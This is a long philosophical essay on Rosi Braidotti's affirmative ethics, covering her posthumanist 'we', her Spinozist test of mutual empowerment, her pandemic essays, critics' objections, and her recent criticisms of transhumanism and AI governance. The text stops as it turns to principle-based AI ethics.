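# Rosi Braidotti's affirmative ethics and what it implies for AI ethics

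## What "we are in this together, but we are not one and the same" means

Affirmative ethics is the moral philosophy of Rosi Braidotti, a feminist philosopher in the continental European tradition. It judges relations by whether they increase the shared power to act, and it treats working through pain as part of reaching such relations. Braidotti often summarizes its starting point as "we are in this together, but we are not one and the same". Her direct remarks on artificial intelligence are few and mostly recent, so any account of what her ethics implies for AI has to begin with this general claim about who "we" are.

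Braidotti was born in Italy, grew up in Australia and studied philosophy at the Sorbonne. In 1988 she began teaching at Utrecht University, where she is now professor emerita. In *Nomadic Subjects* (1994), she described the self as a nomad, with no single fixed identity, that changes through its relations with others. She extended this argument from the self to the category of the human in *The Posthuman* (2013), and in *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019) she asked what research and universities might look like once "Man" is no longer their obvious centre.

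Braidotti's position is called critical posthumanism. It rejects both "Man" as the measure of the human and the ranking of humans above all other life. Transhumanism, by contrast, is the view that people should use technology to enhance humans and eventually take them beyond their biological limits. Braidotti thinks transhumanists are still humanists. Her evidence includes the movement's own symbol, H+, short for "Humanity Plus", according to Luisa Posada Kubissa's *Transhumanismo, posthumanismo y feminismo. Rosi Braidotti y lo posthumano*.

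### How the sentence took shape

Braidotti used the first half of this sentence before she used the whole. In *Affirming the Affirmative*, she published an extract from her book *Transpositions* (2006) that contains the words "'we' are in this together". She explains there that "we" includes nonhuman agents, from animals to the biosphere, and that "this" is a shared territory or habitat. The words recur in her *Affirmation versus Vulnerability* (2006), where they describe a joint project of "active, conscious, and desiring citizens", which seems much more centered on humans. Neither text pairs the phrase with "but we are not one and the same", but the extract already contains the idea, since it warns against flattening out structural differences.

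Braidotti used the first half of the phrase as a title in *"We" are in this Together. Posthuman Times and Affirmative Ethics* (2016), a chapter in a book on the artist Goshka Macuga. The full sentence followed in her Tanner Lectures at Yale in March 2017, published as *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2017), where she hyphenates it and uses it as an adjective for a kind of subject. That September she gave a talk titled "Are WE in This Together?", which appears among her *Lectures*.

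In the first year of the pandemic, Braidotti published two essays that used the sentence to describe a crisis and the people in it. *"We" May Be in This Together, but We Are Not All Human* (2020), published in June, has the longest version, since its full title adds that we are not the same. *"We" Are In This Together, But We Are Not One and the Same* (2020) appeared in August in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry*.

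### The parts of the sentence

Braidotti keeps "we" in quotation marks because she thinks nobody is entitled to assume it. In Braidotti and Hlavajova's interview *A Missing People*, she says that politics begins by composing a "we" that was missing until then. People form one when they share an account of their situation and a wish to change it. Brexit is her example of failure, because the Leave and Remain camps had such different pictures of Britain that they hardly seemed to live in the same country. She means *a* people, as opposed to *the* people whom populists invoke, and she includes animals, plants, the planet and technology in it.

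Braidotti uses "we" in two senses without marking the shift. The first includes everyone exposed to a warming climate, whether they like it or not. The second is a group that acts on the problem, which exists only once somebody organises it. In the June essay, "we" are all the inhabitants of the Earth, and then "we" hold a collective responsibility toward other species, where she can only mean humans.

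"This" has changed since 2006. The shared habitat has become the posthuman convergence, her name for the present, in which rapid technological change, environmental destruction and growing inequality occur together. Braidotti defines it by two events: the Fourth Industrial Revolution, meaning the current wave of digital and biological technologies, and the Sixth Extinction, the mass loss of species that humans are now causing. A lecture announcement from KHM, the media arts academy in Cologne, puts unequal access to wealth and technology beside them as a third change. (She also uses "convergence" for the meeting of two lines of criticism, one aimed at "Man" and one at the ranking of species, but the historical sense is the one at work in the sentence.)

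A photograph from the Tanner Lectures illustrates the idea with greenhouses at El Ejido in Spain. Braidotti remarks that such greenhouses may look like moon stations, but unregistered migrants pick most of the produce, moving from site to site with the harvest. The technology, the remade landscape and the disposable workers are all in one place, and an accurate account of how the tomatoes are grown has to include all three.

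"Together" means interdependence and shared exposure, not agreement. The idea rests on *zoe*, Braidotti's word for the life that runs through all living things and does not depend on humans. She contrasts it with *bios*, the portion of life that Western thought has traditionally reserved for humans. During the lockdowns she pointed to the spring flowers, which came up anyway. In the Tanner Lectures she extends *zoe* to self-organising technological networks, so her "together" includes more than that of most ecological ethics.

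"Not one and the same" refers first to unequal location. People differ, in Braidotti's words, in their access to "social and legal entitlements, technologies, safety, prosperity, and good health services". "Not one" also applies within each subject, a meaning that is easier to see in the 2017 version. A self has several layers and allegiances, which can conflict.

The "but" also matters, because the sentence needs both halves. Any government that wants the poor to be patient could use "we are in this together" on its own. "We are not one and the same" would only list grievances if it stood alone, and would give no one a reason to respond to anyone else.

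### The argument of the 2020 essay

The first half of the August essay consists of six short reflections on who "we" are. Braidotti says they have almost the form of fragments, but one can pull an argument out of them:

1. "Human" has worked as a ranked category, modelled on one kind of man.
2. Crises do the most harm to those whom the ranking places low.
3. So anyone who speaks of an undifferentiated humanity in a crisis hides who bears the cost.

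The man in the first premise is white, heterosexual, able-bodied and urban, has a European outlook and speaks a standard language. Below him Braidotti places the "sexualized" others (women and LGBTQ+ people), the "racialized" others (non-Europeans and indigenous peoples) and the "naturalized" others (animals, plants, the Earth). Together they often make up the majority. The Tanner Lectures give more of the history. In 1791 Olympe de Gouges answered the French Revolution's rights of man with a declaration of the rights of woman, and she was later guillotined. The Haitian Revolution began the same year. Its leader, Toussaint L'Ouverture, tried to apply the principle of equality to enslaved people in the colonies, and French forces defeated him.

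Braidotti uses COVID-19 to support the second premise. She writes that such viruses "discriminate just as much as humans do". This is defensible if it means that exposure and treatment follow existing inequalities, but it is literally false, since a virus has no prejudices. Among these inequalities, the June essay names class, race, disability, access to health care, and public services run down by austerity. Braidotti gives no mortality figures, so the premise relies on what her readers already know. She also calls the pandemic man-made, the result of the abuse of animals. The origin of the virus was unsettled when she wrote, but her argument does not depend on that claim, because poor people without a doctor are worse off wherever the virus came from.

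The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. That people have used "human" to rank does not mean every appeal to humanity hides the cost. A doctor who demands vaccines for all human beings uses the undifferentiated word to expose an unequal distribution. The premises support a narrower claim, that an appeal to humanity hides the cost unless the speaker also says how people's situations differ. The second half of Braidotti's sentence, "but we are not one and the same", is a reminder to do so.

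She also suggests where to look for better ways of thinking. Many cultures never adopted the European split between nature and culture, and she wants Europeans to learn from them. She credits feminist theory with showing how to think about equality and difference together. She adds that Indigenous peoples have long experience of the kind of catastrophe that Europeans are only now beginning to fear.

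### A subject with a location

Even if "Man" is a bad model of the subject, someone still has to act and take responsibility for those actions. Braidotti proposes a subject that is embodied, embedded and affective. It thinks with a particular body, lives inside institutions and ecosystems, and can affect others and be affected by them. Its relations form it, so no finished self exists before them. Braidotti describes the individual as a portion of forces stable enough to go through constant change without being destroyed.

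Braidotti holds this subject to account through the politics of location, a feminist principle she takes from the poet and essayist Adrienne Rich. The principle is that people think and act from particular social and bodily positions and must account for them. A location is both a place and a history, including how one came to be there. In her conversation with Hlavajova, Braidotti applies this to Europe and North America, arguing that the West has to stop imagining itself as the centre of the world and negotiate a place among many centres. That takes some unlearning of privilege, which is more demanding than declaring one's identity at the start of a talk.

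Braidotti's subject is very different from the autonomous rational individual of Kant and much liberal theory, who can step back from circumstances and judge by a reason that all persons share. Philosophers such as Sabina Lovibond worry that abandoning that individual also means losing moral authority. Braidotti replies that ethics should attend less to a subject's intentions than to the effects of its actions on others. This is a decent reply, since courts and families hold people responsible every day without first establishing that they formed their own characters.

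Braidotti's position is also quite different from relativism, although critics often conflate the two. A relativist holds that a judgement is right only relative to a standpoint. For Braidotti, every account is partial, but all are accounts of one shared world, and some are more adequate than others. She claims for her ethics "a universalistic reach, if not a universalistic aspiration", and the abstract of her *Nomadic Ethics* (2013) lists relativism among the pitfalls to avoid. She says less about how to test which accounts are more adequate. When she discusses Brexit, she says that people need to agree on the basic features of the world they live in, but she offers no way there of deciding which camp's account was less adequate.

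### What holds the "we" together

People who were never fully counted as "human" may well ask why they should help now that the comfortable are frightened. If "we" differ as much as Braidotti says, what is solidarity based on? In the June essay, she writes that "Sameness must not be a pre-requisite for equity, respect, and solidarity". In her account, solidarity is based on interdependence instead. She argues in an interview with the Harvard Graduate School of Design that survival requires people on the margins and people in power to work together.

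Mutual dependence is not enough for solidarity. The owner of a greenhouse and the migrant who picks the crop depend on each other, but nobody would call that solidarity. Each has a stake in what the other does, but that does not make the terms fair. Braidotti answers this problem better with her idea that people must compose a "we". Solidarity then comes from organising, and she can point to cases such as the environmental justice movement that joins First Nations peoples, anti-colonial groups and media activists in disputes over land and water, usually against mining companies. These groups can organise without a common identity, but they need some standard for telling a good relation from an exploitative one, which Braidotti looks for in Spinoza's account of the power to act.

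Posada Kubissa, a feminist philosopher in Madrid, doubts that coalitions this broad can keep a purpose. She suspects that if feminism multiplies its subjects, it may dissolve the one subject that could take on a well-defined project of emancipation, and central issues such as the feminisation of poverty may disappear. Her criticism is partly unfair, because a passage she quotes from Braidotti names impoverished people among those whom feminism should empower. But they are part of a long list, and the passage doesn't make them a priority.

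Posada Kubissa's complaint about surrogacy is harder to answer. Braidotti includes surrogacy among new reproductive practices that she says an affirmative relational ethics helps us understand. Posada Kubissa objects that Braidotti doesn't engage with the many feminists who see it as exploitation of women's bodies. Braidotti's own politics of location gives us reason to ask about the positions of both the surrogate and the commissioning parents.

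Another objection is that protest against exclusion seems to rely on a universal norm of equality. To complain that "Man" shut women and enslaved people out of humanity is to say that they belonged inside, and Toussaint appealed to exactly such a norm. Braidotti leaves little room for this in the August essay, where she writes that appeals to the "human" are "always discriminatory". In the June essay she writes more carefully that appeals to a common humanity mislead "except as aspirational goals". This version is better because it lets her reject "Man" as a description of humanity and keep equality as an aim. She does keep it, since in the same essay she endorses the equal worth of all living entities, a universal norm wider than most humanists accept. The objection therefore refutes little more than her claim that such appeals are "always" discriminatory.

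The sociologist Simon Susen, in a 2021 assessment of Braidotti's posthuman thesis, finds this wider "we" both vague and presumptuous. It is unclear whether it covers all living beings or only some, and he thinks it far-fetched that everyone is becoming posthuman. If people are as unequally placed as she says, they must also become posthuman to unequal degrees, and Susen thinks her formula is merely rhetorical unless she properly acknowledges this. He also warns that without an account of what is distinctive about humans, such as language, self-awareness and moral reasoning, her position leads to "vitalist relativism", which puts human rights on the same level as the supposed rights of anything else. He still considers her framework powerful for thinking about exclusion and empathy.

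The charge of vagueness is fair, because Braidotti shifts between a "we" that is exposed and a "we" that acts. Her position on moral agency is easier to defend than Susen allows. A river can belong to the "we" in the sense that harm to it counts, without having any duties, and Braidotti seems to assume this when she writes of responsibility *toward* other species. But the idea of equal worth doesn't help a health ministry decide what to do when killing the animals that carry a virus would save human lives.

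## How affirmative ethics works

Braidotti's standard for telling good relations from bad ones comes from Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher. She interprets him through the work of Gilles Deleuze, with whom she studied in Paris. Spinoza argues in his *Ethics* (1677) that only one substance exists, which he calls God or Nature. He regards stones, dogs and people as ways in which this substance exists, and mind and body as two aspects of the same thing. In *Anthropos Redux* (2016), Braidotti concludes that humans differ from everything else only as variations of the same matter.

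### From conatus to a criterion

Spinoza holds that each thing strives to persist in its being, and he calls this striving *conatus*. Encounters with other things raise or lower a thing's power to act. He calls the rise joy and the fall sadness, so joy in his sense is closer to regaining the use of a hand than to a good mood.

In *Anthropos Redux*, Braidotti redefines conatus as the freedom to affect others and be affected by them, and in the Tanner Lectures she describes life as a desire to continue "by becoming other than itself". Spinoza partly supports this reading, since he calls a thing useful if it makes a body able to affect and be affected in more ways. The emphasis on change comes more from Deleuze and Nietzsche. Her ethics needs that emphasis because people can persist while shutting strangers out, so persistence alone gives them no reason to be open.

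She also distinguishes two kinds of power: *potentia*, the capacity to act, and *potestas*, control that restricts others. *The Virtual as Affirmative Praxis* (Braidotti, 2022) treats the two as occurring together, as facets of one process. For example, a teacher exercises potestas by grading an essay, while the student gains potentia by learning to argue as they write it.

A relation is therefore good if it increases the capacity of those in it to act and to relate to others. Braidotti writes of "mutually empowering relationships", so a gain for one party is not enough. Her example of the greenhouses of El Ejido can be extended to show this. A good harvest increases the grower's capacity, but the unregistered picker, despite earning a wage, cannot safely complain, sue or hold out for better terms. The relation fails the test even though both parties need it. Giving the picker legal papers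 would probably repair it better than kinder treatment from the grower.

Braidotti offers no unit for measuring capacity and no rule for cases in which one party gains and another loses. *Affirmation versus Vulnerability* makes such cases look rarer than they are, because it argues that people who harm others immediately lose some of their own potentia. Braidotti also answers Hegel's objection that Spinoza cannot explain conflict because he has no theory of negation. She accepts that interests clash, but says that all subjects share a common nature, which gives them common ground on which to negotiate. This is rather optimistic, since sharing a nature does not make the bargaining positions of the grower and the picker any more equal.

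### Working through pain

Ethics usually starts after the damage, when people are already hurt, frightened or stuck. Braidotti wants a practice that turns this condition into a capacity to act. She does not number its steps, but one can put them in this order:

1. Map the situation, including one's own place in it.
2. Acknowledge the pain.
3. Understand what causes it.
4. Detach it from resentment and paralysis.
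5. Turn it into action with others.
6. Stop at what the body or the group can sustain.

Braidotti calls the map a cartography. It sets out who holds power and how, and whoever draws it must include their own position. In Braidotti and Regan's interview *Our Times Are Always Out of Joint* (2017), she points out that academic critics of capitalism buy phones and travel like everyone else, so they are part of the problem they describe.

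The pain in the second step may come from an injury or from giving up a familiar identity. Braidotti compares giving up an identity to shedding an old skin, and thinks migrants and refugees know this loss best. She takes from Édouard Glissant, the Martinican poet and philosopher, the idea that people who lose a fixed origin can turn the loss into several forms of belonging.

Braidotti is inconsistent about whether people should look for the causes of their pain. In *Affirmation versus Vulnerability*, she says that people in distress ask "Why me?" and that the answer is "for no reason at all". Her example is the painter Frida Kahlo, who she says took the tram that crashed and not the next one (Kahlo was in fact on a bus that a tram hit). She concludes that even trying to find the source of the hurt is futile. Yet in *Intelligence, Affirmative Ethics and the Anti-Fascist Life* (2025), she wants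 people to work through pain, anger, greed and fear until they understand the sources better.

One can reconcile the two positions by separating the victim's luck from the event. Nobody can say why one office worker missed the train to the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 and another caught it, but the attack had planners and motives. Writing in 2006, Braidotti conflates the two, even for the Holocaust, where survival often depended on chance but the perpetrators chose their victims deliberately.

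Braidotti calls an affect negative when it stops movement. A betrayal or a trauma can fix people in a "rigid, eternal present tense". The fourth step loosens its hold by depersonalising the event, so that it no longer defines the person who suffered it. Braidotti also wants to suspend the quest for claims and compensation. Her examples include the restitution of property stolen in the Holocaust and claims by descendants of enslaved Africans. Drawing on Jean-François Lyotard and Primo Levi, she argues that no payment is commensurate with such a wound. That is true, but people can want a stolen house back without believing that its return makes up for a murder. Even her model, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, had a committee on reparations and recommended payments to victims.

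The final step is to set limits so that the process doesn't destroy the people who undertake it. Braidotti calls these limits "thresholds of sustainability". If ethics is an experiment in how much a body can do, people need to know when they have gone too far. She thinks they can tell from their bodies, and she reads illness, nausea and anxiety as warnings that mean "too much!" She has in mind her own political generation, which came of age in the 1970s and took enormous risks, some of which did lasting harm.

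These warnings are less reliable than Braidotti suggests. A man can also feel fear and nausea because his new neighbours are foreign, while someone in a violent home may stop feeling alarm. She also treats "I can't take it anymore!" as the point where change becomes possible, so the same feeling can be a reason either to stop or to begin. A group would have to discuss such feelings before acting on them.

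### The fear and exhaustion of 2020

In *"We" Are In This Together*, Braidotti (2020) applies this practice to the first months of COVID-19. She starts with fear, fatigue and despair, which she thinks were already widespread in rich urban societies before the lockdowns. Together they produce a feeling of "utter impotence". People see fewer things they could do, their ties to others fragment, and they begin to want an external power to organise their lives. This is sadness in Spinoza's sense, a fall in the power to act.

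Braidotti begins her map by asking whose anxiety dominates the public debate. An office worker who is afraid at home is in a different position from the refugees she mentions on Manus Island, in Papua New Guinea, where Australia detained asylum seekers. She then turns to pain, calling for collective mourning of the human and nonhuman dead and saying it would be shameless to build theories on their bodies. The causes she names include austerity and the abuse of animals.

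To keep fear from paralyzing people, Braidotti asks readers to resist apocalyptic thinking and self-pity. In her words, "this is a time to organize, not to agonize". She recommends making friends with death, because knowing that time is limited can give people energy. She proposes community-based experiments in how, and how fast, people can change the way they live. Meanwhile, they have to "dose" how much of the world's pain they take in.

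Braidotti does not specify the experiments, but the neighbourhood groups that delivered food and medicine that spring are a good candidate. A frightened person who joined one had something useful to do, got to know the neighbours, and could let someone else take over when tired. Those who received deliveries could stay safely at home. Both groups gained some power to act, although the deliveries could not restore the hospital budgets that governments had cut.

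Braidotti's confidence rests on the claim that the desire to persevere in living is inexhaustible. Severe depression and suicide look like counterexamples. Spinoza held that nothing destroys itself from its own nature, and that in suicide external causes overpower the conatus, the striving to persevere. Braidotti could say the same, but she would then have to accept that the desire can run out in practice. A burnt-out nurse, for example, needs sleep and more colleagues before she can rework her pain.

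### Neither optimism nor acceptance

In her affirmative ethics, Braidotti commits herself only to the belief that people can transform painful affects. This does not require optimism, since an activist can believe it while expecting to lose the next election. Braidotti rejects both cheerfulness and surrender, which the word "affirmation" can suggest because affirming something often means approving of it. After Hillary Clinton lost in 2016, Braidotti called the defeat traumatic in a response published by il manifesto global. She asked readers to acknowledge the pain and learn from mistakes before building a new political practice.

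Affirmation is harder to distinguish from acceptance, because Braidotti also praises *amor fati*, the love of fate, and wants people to be "worthy of what happens to us". She answers with Deleuze's distinction between the actual and the virtual. The actual is the present as it stands, which she describes as a record of what people are ceasing to be. The virtual is what they could become, a real capacity they have not yet used. Affirmation means affirming the virtual, which often requires refusing the actual. For example, tenants who organise a rent strike in a mouldy building refuse their conditions and affirm what they can do together.

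In *The Virtual as Affirmative Praxis*, Braidotti translates her "yes" as "I prefer not to comply". She had already treated this combination of affirmation and refusal as a paradox in *On Putting the Active back into Activism* (2010), where she asked how people can create hope while resisting the present. In *The Philosophy of the Big Yes* (2024), she pairs affirmation with criticism of transhumanism and political populism, which she says reinforce exclusion and human exceptionalism. In the same text, she wants communities to work out several posthuman futures through democratic dialogue and does not prescribe a single one.

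### Ethics against Kantian morality

In *Affirmation versus Vulnerability*, Braidotti uses "morality" for established sets of rules and "ethics" for the forces, desires and values that empower people. Her main opponent is Immanuel Kant, who held that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, and that people should act only on principles they could will as universal laws. Braidotti instead gives more weight to effects than to intentions, and starts from relations rather than from a law that binds every rational being. She also includes "planetary forces" among the others who matter, while Kant recognised direct duties only to persons.

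Braidotti's account of Kant is partly a straw man. She describes his imperative as a rule against doing to others what you would not want done to you, but Kant rejects that maxim in the *Groundwork* as unfit to be a universal law, partly because a criminal could use it to argue with the judge. She also credits Kantians with a "moral imperative to avoid pain". Kant taught no such imperative, and he thought respect for the moral law was itself painful because it humbles people's self-conceit.

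Kantians can also reply that rules protect people whom nobody feels related to. A guard on Manus Island who feels nothing for a detainee is still forbidden to beat him, and the detainee can appeal to that rule in court. If the detainee's safety depended on the guard's capacity for relation, he would be least protected from guards like this one, who pose the greatest danger to him.

Braidotti could answer that a relation, in her sense, exists whether or not anyone feels it, so the guard and the detainee are connected even if the guard doesn't notice. But something still has to make the guard act on that connection, and a rule is the obvious candidate. She relies on rules herself in the 2020 essay, when she protests that people kill refugees and others without being held accountable. A better version of her position would keep rights and judge them by what they enable people to do. She partly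 allows for this in 2006, when she says that poststructuralist ethics is not *confined* to rights and law, though she later sets her ethics against "the moral philosophy of rights".

### Vulnerability and mourning

Braidotti bases ethics on the power to act, while other philosophers who doubt the self-sufficient individual base it on vulnerability. For Emmanuel Levinas, ethics begins when another person's exposed face makes a demand one has not chosen. In *Precarious Life* (2004), Judith Butler argues that grief reveals how deeply people depend on one another, and that public mourning marks some lives as worth grieving and leaves others out. Braidotti has "enormous respect" for the tradition of Levinas and Derrida but wants an ethics that stresses "positivity and not mourning". According to the Harvard Graduate School of Design, she thinks dwelling in pain creates inertia.

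Braidotti's approach is closer to Butler's than their topics at a 2014 discussion in Oslo suggest. At that event, held with members of the Russian protest group Pussy Riot who had recently left prison, Butler spoke about mourning and violence, and Braidotti about anonymity and affirmation. But Braidotti told Regan that people can combine the two approaches, and in 2020 she herself called for mourning. Mourning can also be the kind of collective action she wants, as when families read out the names of relatives the police have killed.

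Levinas is more of a problem for Braidotti. She writes that her ethics has no distinction between self and other "in the traditional mode", only variations of intensity within a common life. But a woman might sit for weeks with her dying father while his powers fail and the vigil wears her out. Braidotti could say that the daughter's capacity to relate grows, and perhaps it does. The daughter would be right to stay even if it did not, and for Levinas her father's need is reason enough.

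### Anger and the negative

Noys (2010), in *The Persistence of the Negative*, attacks what he calls affirmationism, a consensus in favour of affirmation that he finds in Derrida, Deleuze, Bruno Latour, Antonio Negri and Alain Badiou. He does not name Braidotti among these targets, but she builds directly on Deleuze. Brits (2010), in the review *Benjamin Noys, The Persistence of the Negative*, explains the practical worry that when everyone has to be productive and positive, critique starts to look like resentment or a childish taste for destruction. Some feminist critics of the affirmative turn object more sharply that a migrant who keeps talking about racism comes across as someone who will not let go of suffering, and that listeners treat the complaint as the cause of the bad feeling. An ethics that tells people to transform their pain could give listeners an excuse to respond this way.

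Braidotti supplies some of the evidence for this. In 2022 she quotes a list of "sad passions" from Deleuze's account of Spinoza that puts anger and indignation alongside envy and cruelty. She adds that marginalised people are "epistemologically ahead of the rest" because they have long practice in bearing negativity. In 2006 she even says that only people who have been hurt are in a position not to return the violence. She means this as a tribute, but it leaves most of the work to the people who were hurt.

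Braidotti's defence is that the negative should have "an analytic, not a substantive, force". People need it to diagnose what is wrong, but should not make it their goal. Her criterion supports a more generous view of anger. Millions of angry people joined the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Her essay from that year mentions the protests as part of a movement of excluded groups to centre stage. The protesters' anger brought strangers together and increased what they could do, so by her test it was not simply a sad passion.

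Spinoza writes in his unfinished *Political Treatise* that a common fear, or a desire to avenge a common injury, can unite a multitude. In *Besides affirmationism*, Dekeyser and Jellis (2020) make the compatible point that theorists can give up dialectics, the Hegelian model of change through opposition, and still keep a place for negativity. Braidotti has good reason to oppose anger that isolates people or makes them cruel, but much less reason to oppose all anger.

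### When a fascist movement makes people feel powerful

Fear and the desire for revenge also unite lynch mobs. A man who marches behind a leader with thousands of others may feel stronger than he ever has, and anyone who defends an ethics of empowerment has to explain what is wrong with that.

According to Braidotti, he has confused potestas with potentia. In the November 2025 article she writes that affirmative subjects are "not enamoured of power", and that an affirmative life is therefore "the anti-fascist life". The phrases echo Michel Foucault's preface to Deleuze and Félix Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus*, in which he called the book an introduction to the non-fascist life. Fascism in this sense includes everyday habits of domination and submission, or "micro-fascisms", as well as parties and regimes. In 2022 Braidotti described micro-fascism as a decrease in the desire for freedom. *How to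 live the anti-fascist life* (2023), EUI's announcement of a lecture she gave near Florence, describes the anti-fascist life as a permanent critique of power and of racist and other exclusions.

On this view the marcher only seems to gain. In the Tanner Lectures, Braidotti says that "despotic glee in humiliating others" also harms the perpetrators, because it reduces their capacity to relate. She could draw more on Spinoza here. She writes in 2006 that desires "can never be excessive", but Spinoza says this only of desires that arise from reason. He thinks other desires can be excessive. Pleasure can be too, when it fixes on one part of a person at the expense of the rest, so the marcher's pleasure can be real and still be bad for him.

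In her interview with Regan, Braidotti applies her criterion to nationalism. She grants that national pride gives self-respect to people in places such as Liverpool, where she saw streets neglected for decades. But she measures empowerment by how much difference people can take in and how much of the world they can engage with, so she condemns Brexit as a despotic turn.

Braidotti's criterion of mutual empowerment rules out a movement that persecutes a minority, provided that the minority counts as part of the relation. The movement may make its followers more confident, but people in the minority lose their safety and sometimes their lives, so the empowerment is not mutual. A fascist, however, denies that these people count, and to answer him Braidotti has to rely on her universal norm of equal worth. The idea that persecutors damage themselves cannot replace that norm, because some persecutors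 had loving families and plenty of friends, and what they did would have been wrong even if it had enriched their lives.

Brexit is less clear. A Leave voter could say that leaving the European Union increased British citizens' power to govern themselves, and a Remain voter could say that it reduced their power to live and work among other Europeans. Both are claims about potentia, but judging them by how much otherness people can absorb favours Remain from the start. Openness also cannot be unlimited. An anti-fascist group has to keep fascists out, and many colonised peoples won their freedom through nationalist movements. Braidotti has to decide who is dominating whom before she can use her criterion to distinguish those movements from the ones she opposes.

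## What Braidotti says about AI

Braidotti's main text on AI is *Posthuman Ethics for AI*, a short essay published in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry* in August 2025. In it, Braidotti (2025) argues that a few technology companies and their owners are dominating others and remaking humanity without consulting most people.

Braidotti starts from "an assumption of technophilia" and takes pride and joy in the achievements of science. She traces this attitude to the cyberfeminism of the 1990s, a movement of artists, hackers and theorists who hoped to use digital technology against the patriarchal culture around it. Her *Interviews* lists an Italian interview from June 2024 with a headline that translates as "Technology will set us free", though an editor probably chose the words.

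### The case against pan-humanity

Braidotti begins with the transhumanist promise that AI will enhance or even replace the human. She thinks this promise rests on the unstated assumption that a single "human" stands for everyone. Her critical term for the result is pan-humanity, one "humanity" that people invoke as if all humans shared one position.

Her next premise, which she also makes in her pandemic essays, is that humans differ in power and in access to technology. As a feminist and a member of the LGBTQ+ community, she worries about who will get to be enhanced, by what procedure and for what purpose. A brain implant that costs as much as a house would enhance only the people who could afford it, not humanity as a whole. She writes that a general appeal to the defence of humanity "does not cut it for me".

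Braidotti's third premise is that algorithms favour outcomes in line with dominant cultural norms and treat difference as "error" or "noise". She has in mind surveillance, automated border control and military drones, where software calculates how likely someone is to belong to a suspect category. She concludes that AI made in the name of humanity can deepen the exclusion of people who never fully counted as human.

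She refers only to "recent scholarship" for the third premise, but there is good evidence for it where software classifies people. *AI ethics through a decolonial lens* (Nemorin and Bonami, 2026) cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that gender classification software varied widely in accuracy between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women.

Language models fit the premise less well. A chatbot can write a competent paragraph about growing up gay in Lagos, so it does not discard difference as noise in any obvious way. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that "bias" is the wrong word for such systems, because bias means deviation from a standard, and an open conversation has neither a standard nor a decision to audit. They ask instead what position a model speaks from when people treat it as if it were speaking. The training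 data, later tuning, the operator's instructions and the conversation itself each add a layer to that position, while vendors present the result as even-handed.

This version of the argument suits Braidotti better than her own because it is closer to the politics of location. The exclusion then comes from presenting one location as if it were none, and her conclusion still follows.

Braidotti's claim that AI wipes out differences is also in tension with her later statement that it can "classify, sort, and hierarchize" people. A border scanner, for example, has to tell people apart, and it doesn't enhance anyone. The most plausible reading is that AI is promised to everyone but treats people differently in practice, because its datasets define a normal person and guards stop whoever departs from that definition. Braidotti would be clearer if she discussed the implant and the scanner separately,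 since the implant harms people who are excluded from using it, while the scanner harms those it singles out.

### Three failures

Braidotti says that the transhumanist return to a universal "human" fails three times. It disrespects the diversity of humans, neglects the complexities of current AI technologies and ignores their effect on the environment. (She also objects to its focus on the long term.)

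She seems to use "complexity" to mean how closely the technology has become part of people. Earlier machines stood apart from their users as something threatening or attractive. Digital systems take over and boost perception, calculation and memory, so nobody can say exactly where the person ends and the device begins. This makes them harder to govern than a steam engine. It also makes it a mistake to think of "upgrading" humans as adding a separate tool to a finished person.

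Braidotti's environmental charge is sound but underdeveloped, and she gives no figures in the essay. In a January 2025 interview, Academia Europaea's *Radicalism, legacy, and the future of the Humanities*, she called for ecological footprinting of digital technologies. But her main example was cryptocurrency, which she said uses as much electricity as Iceland or Argentina, though Argentina uses several times as much as Iceland. She makes the point better in *Cosmic Bells*, a text for the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, where she writes that the most technological sites depend on temperature, soil, water and bacteria to function. A data centre draws on the river and power grid of people who may never use the service it runs.

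*Cosmic Bells* also contains the weakest passage in her writing on AI. She names Elon Musk as transhumanism's most visible political spokesman and Nick Bostrom and James Lovelock as its "chief scientists", and says that transhumanists consider neither the environmental nor the social consequences of technology. Bostrom is a philosopher, and although he helped found the World Transhumanist Association, he is best known for warning that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. That warning doesn't fit the "displaced optimism" she criticizes.

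Lovelock is a stranger choice. He proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things help to regulate conditions on Earth, and developed it with the biologist Lynn Margulis, whom Braidotti praises in the same text. In *Novacene* (2019) he predicted that hyperintelligent machines would succeed humans, but he expected them to keep the planet cool for their own sake, and he had warned about climate change for years. These three men disagree about what the danger is, so an argument against the wealth and power of one does not address the ideas of the others.

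### What she wants instead

Braidotti demands "participation, inclusion, consultation, and regulation". She says little about regulation, except that it could follow the European Commission's proposals. The EU's AI Act, which grew out of those proposals, sorts uses of AI by risk and treats many uses at borders as high-risk. It excludes systems built solely for military purposes, so it would not cover the drones that worry her.

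Her choice of model also puts her at odds with likely allies. Nemorin and Bonami share her concern for marginalised groups and for the Earth, but they see the Act as a way to give European companies room to catch up in the AI race. Braidotti wants Europe to give up its place at the centre, but she does not explain why others should follow its regulators' example.

She also wants new infrastructure, with open access, decentralised networks and community-run projects. Marginalised groups could then reclaim AI for their own empowerment. She describes no working example, but Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, is a good one. It collected recordings of Māori speakers, trained speech recognition software on them, and kept control of the data so that outside companies could not simply take it. The project meets her ethical standard for a relation because it increased what the speakers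 could do with their own language.

In the Berggruen Institute text, Braidotti rejects a "one-size-fits-all model of posthuman evolution" and says that different communities may choose their own ways of becoming posthuman. She credits many Indigenous nations with taking the lead, through control over their own data and through laws that give rights to nature. She adds that some people "may choose democratically not to be enhanced", and that caring for the Earth is then as good a response to technology as any upgrade.

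This idea is attractive but badly needs a decision procedure. Some Deaf people regard cochlear implants as a threat to their language and culture. If a Deaf community refused implants, the refusal would bind children who cannot vote and who would find it harder to learn spoken language later. One community's choice can also remove another's, for instance when firms that use AI outcompete a neighbouring town that does without it. Braidotti says that the values governing these choices are a matter for "the whole citizenry", but she gives no rule for when the citizenry may overrule a community, or when a member may overrule both.

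Her more recent statements are blunter about politics but don't fill this gap. According to the notes for her interview on the podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof, online by June 2026, she sees transhumanism as an attempt by tech oligarchies to replace democracy with "hierarchical, enslaved societies".

### Principles, and who gets to apply them

Most AI ethics of the past decade takes the form of principles. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) cites a review of 84 sets of guidelines that converge on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Another well-known list, by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, includes autonomy and "explicability".

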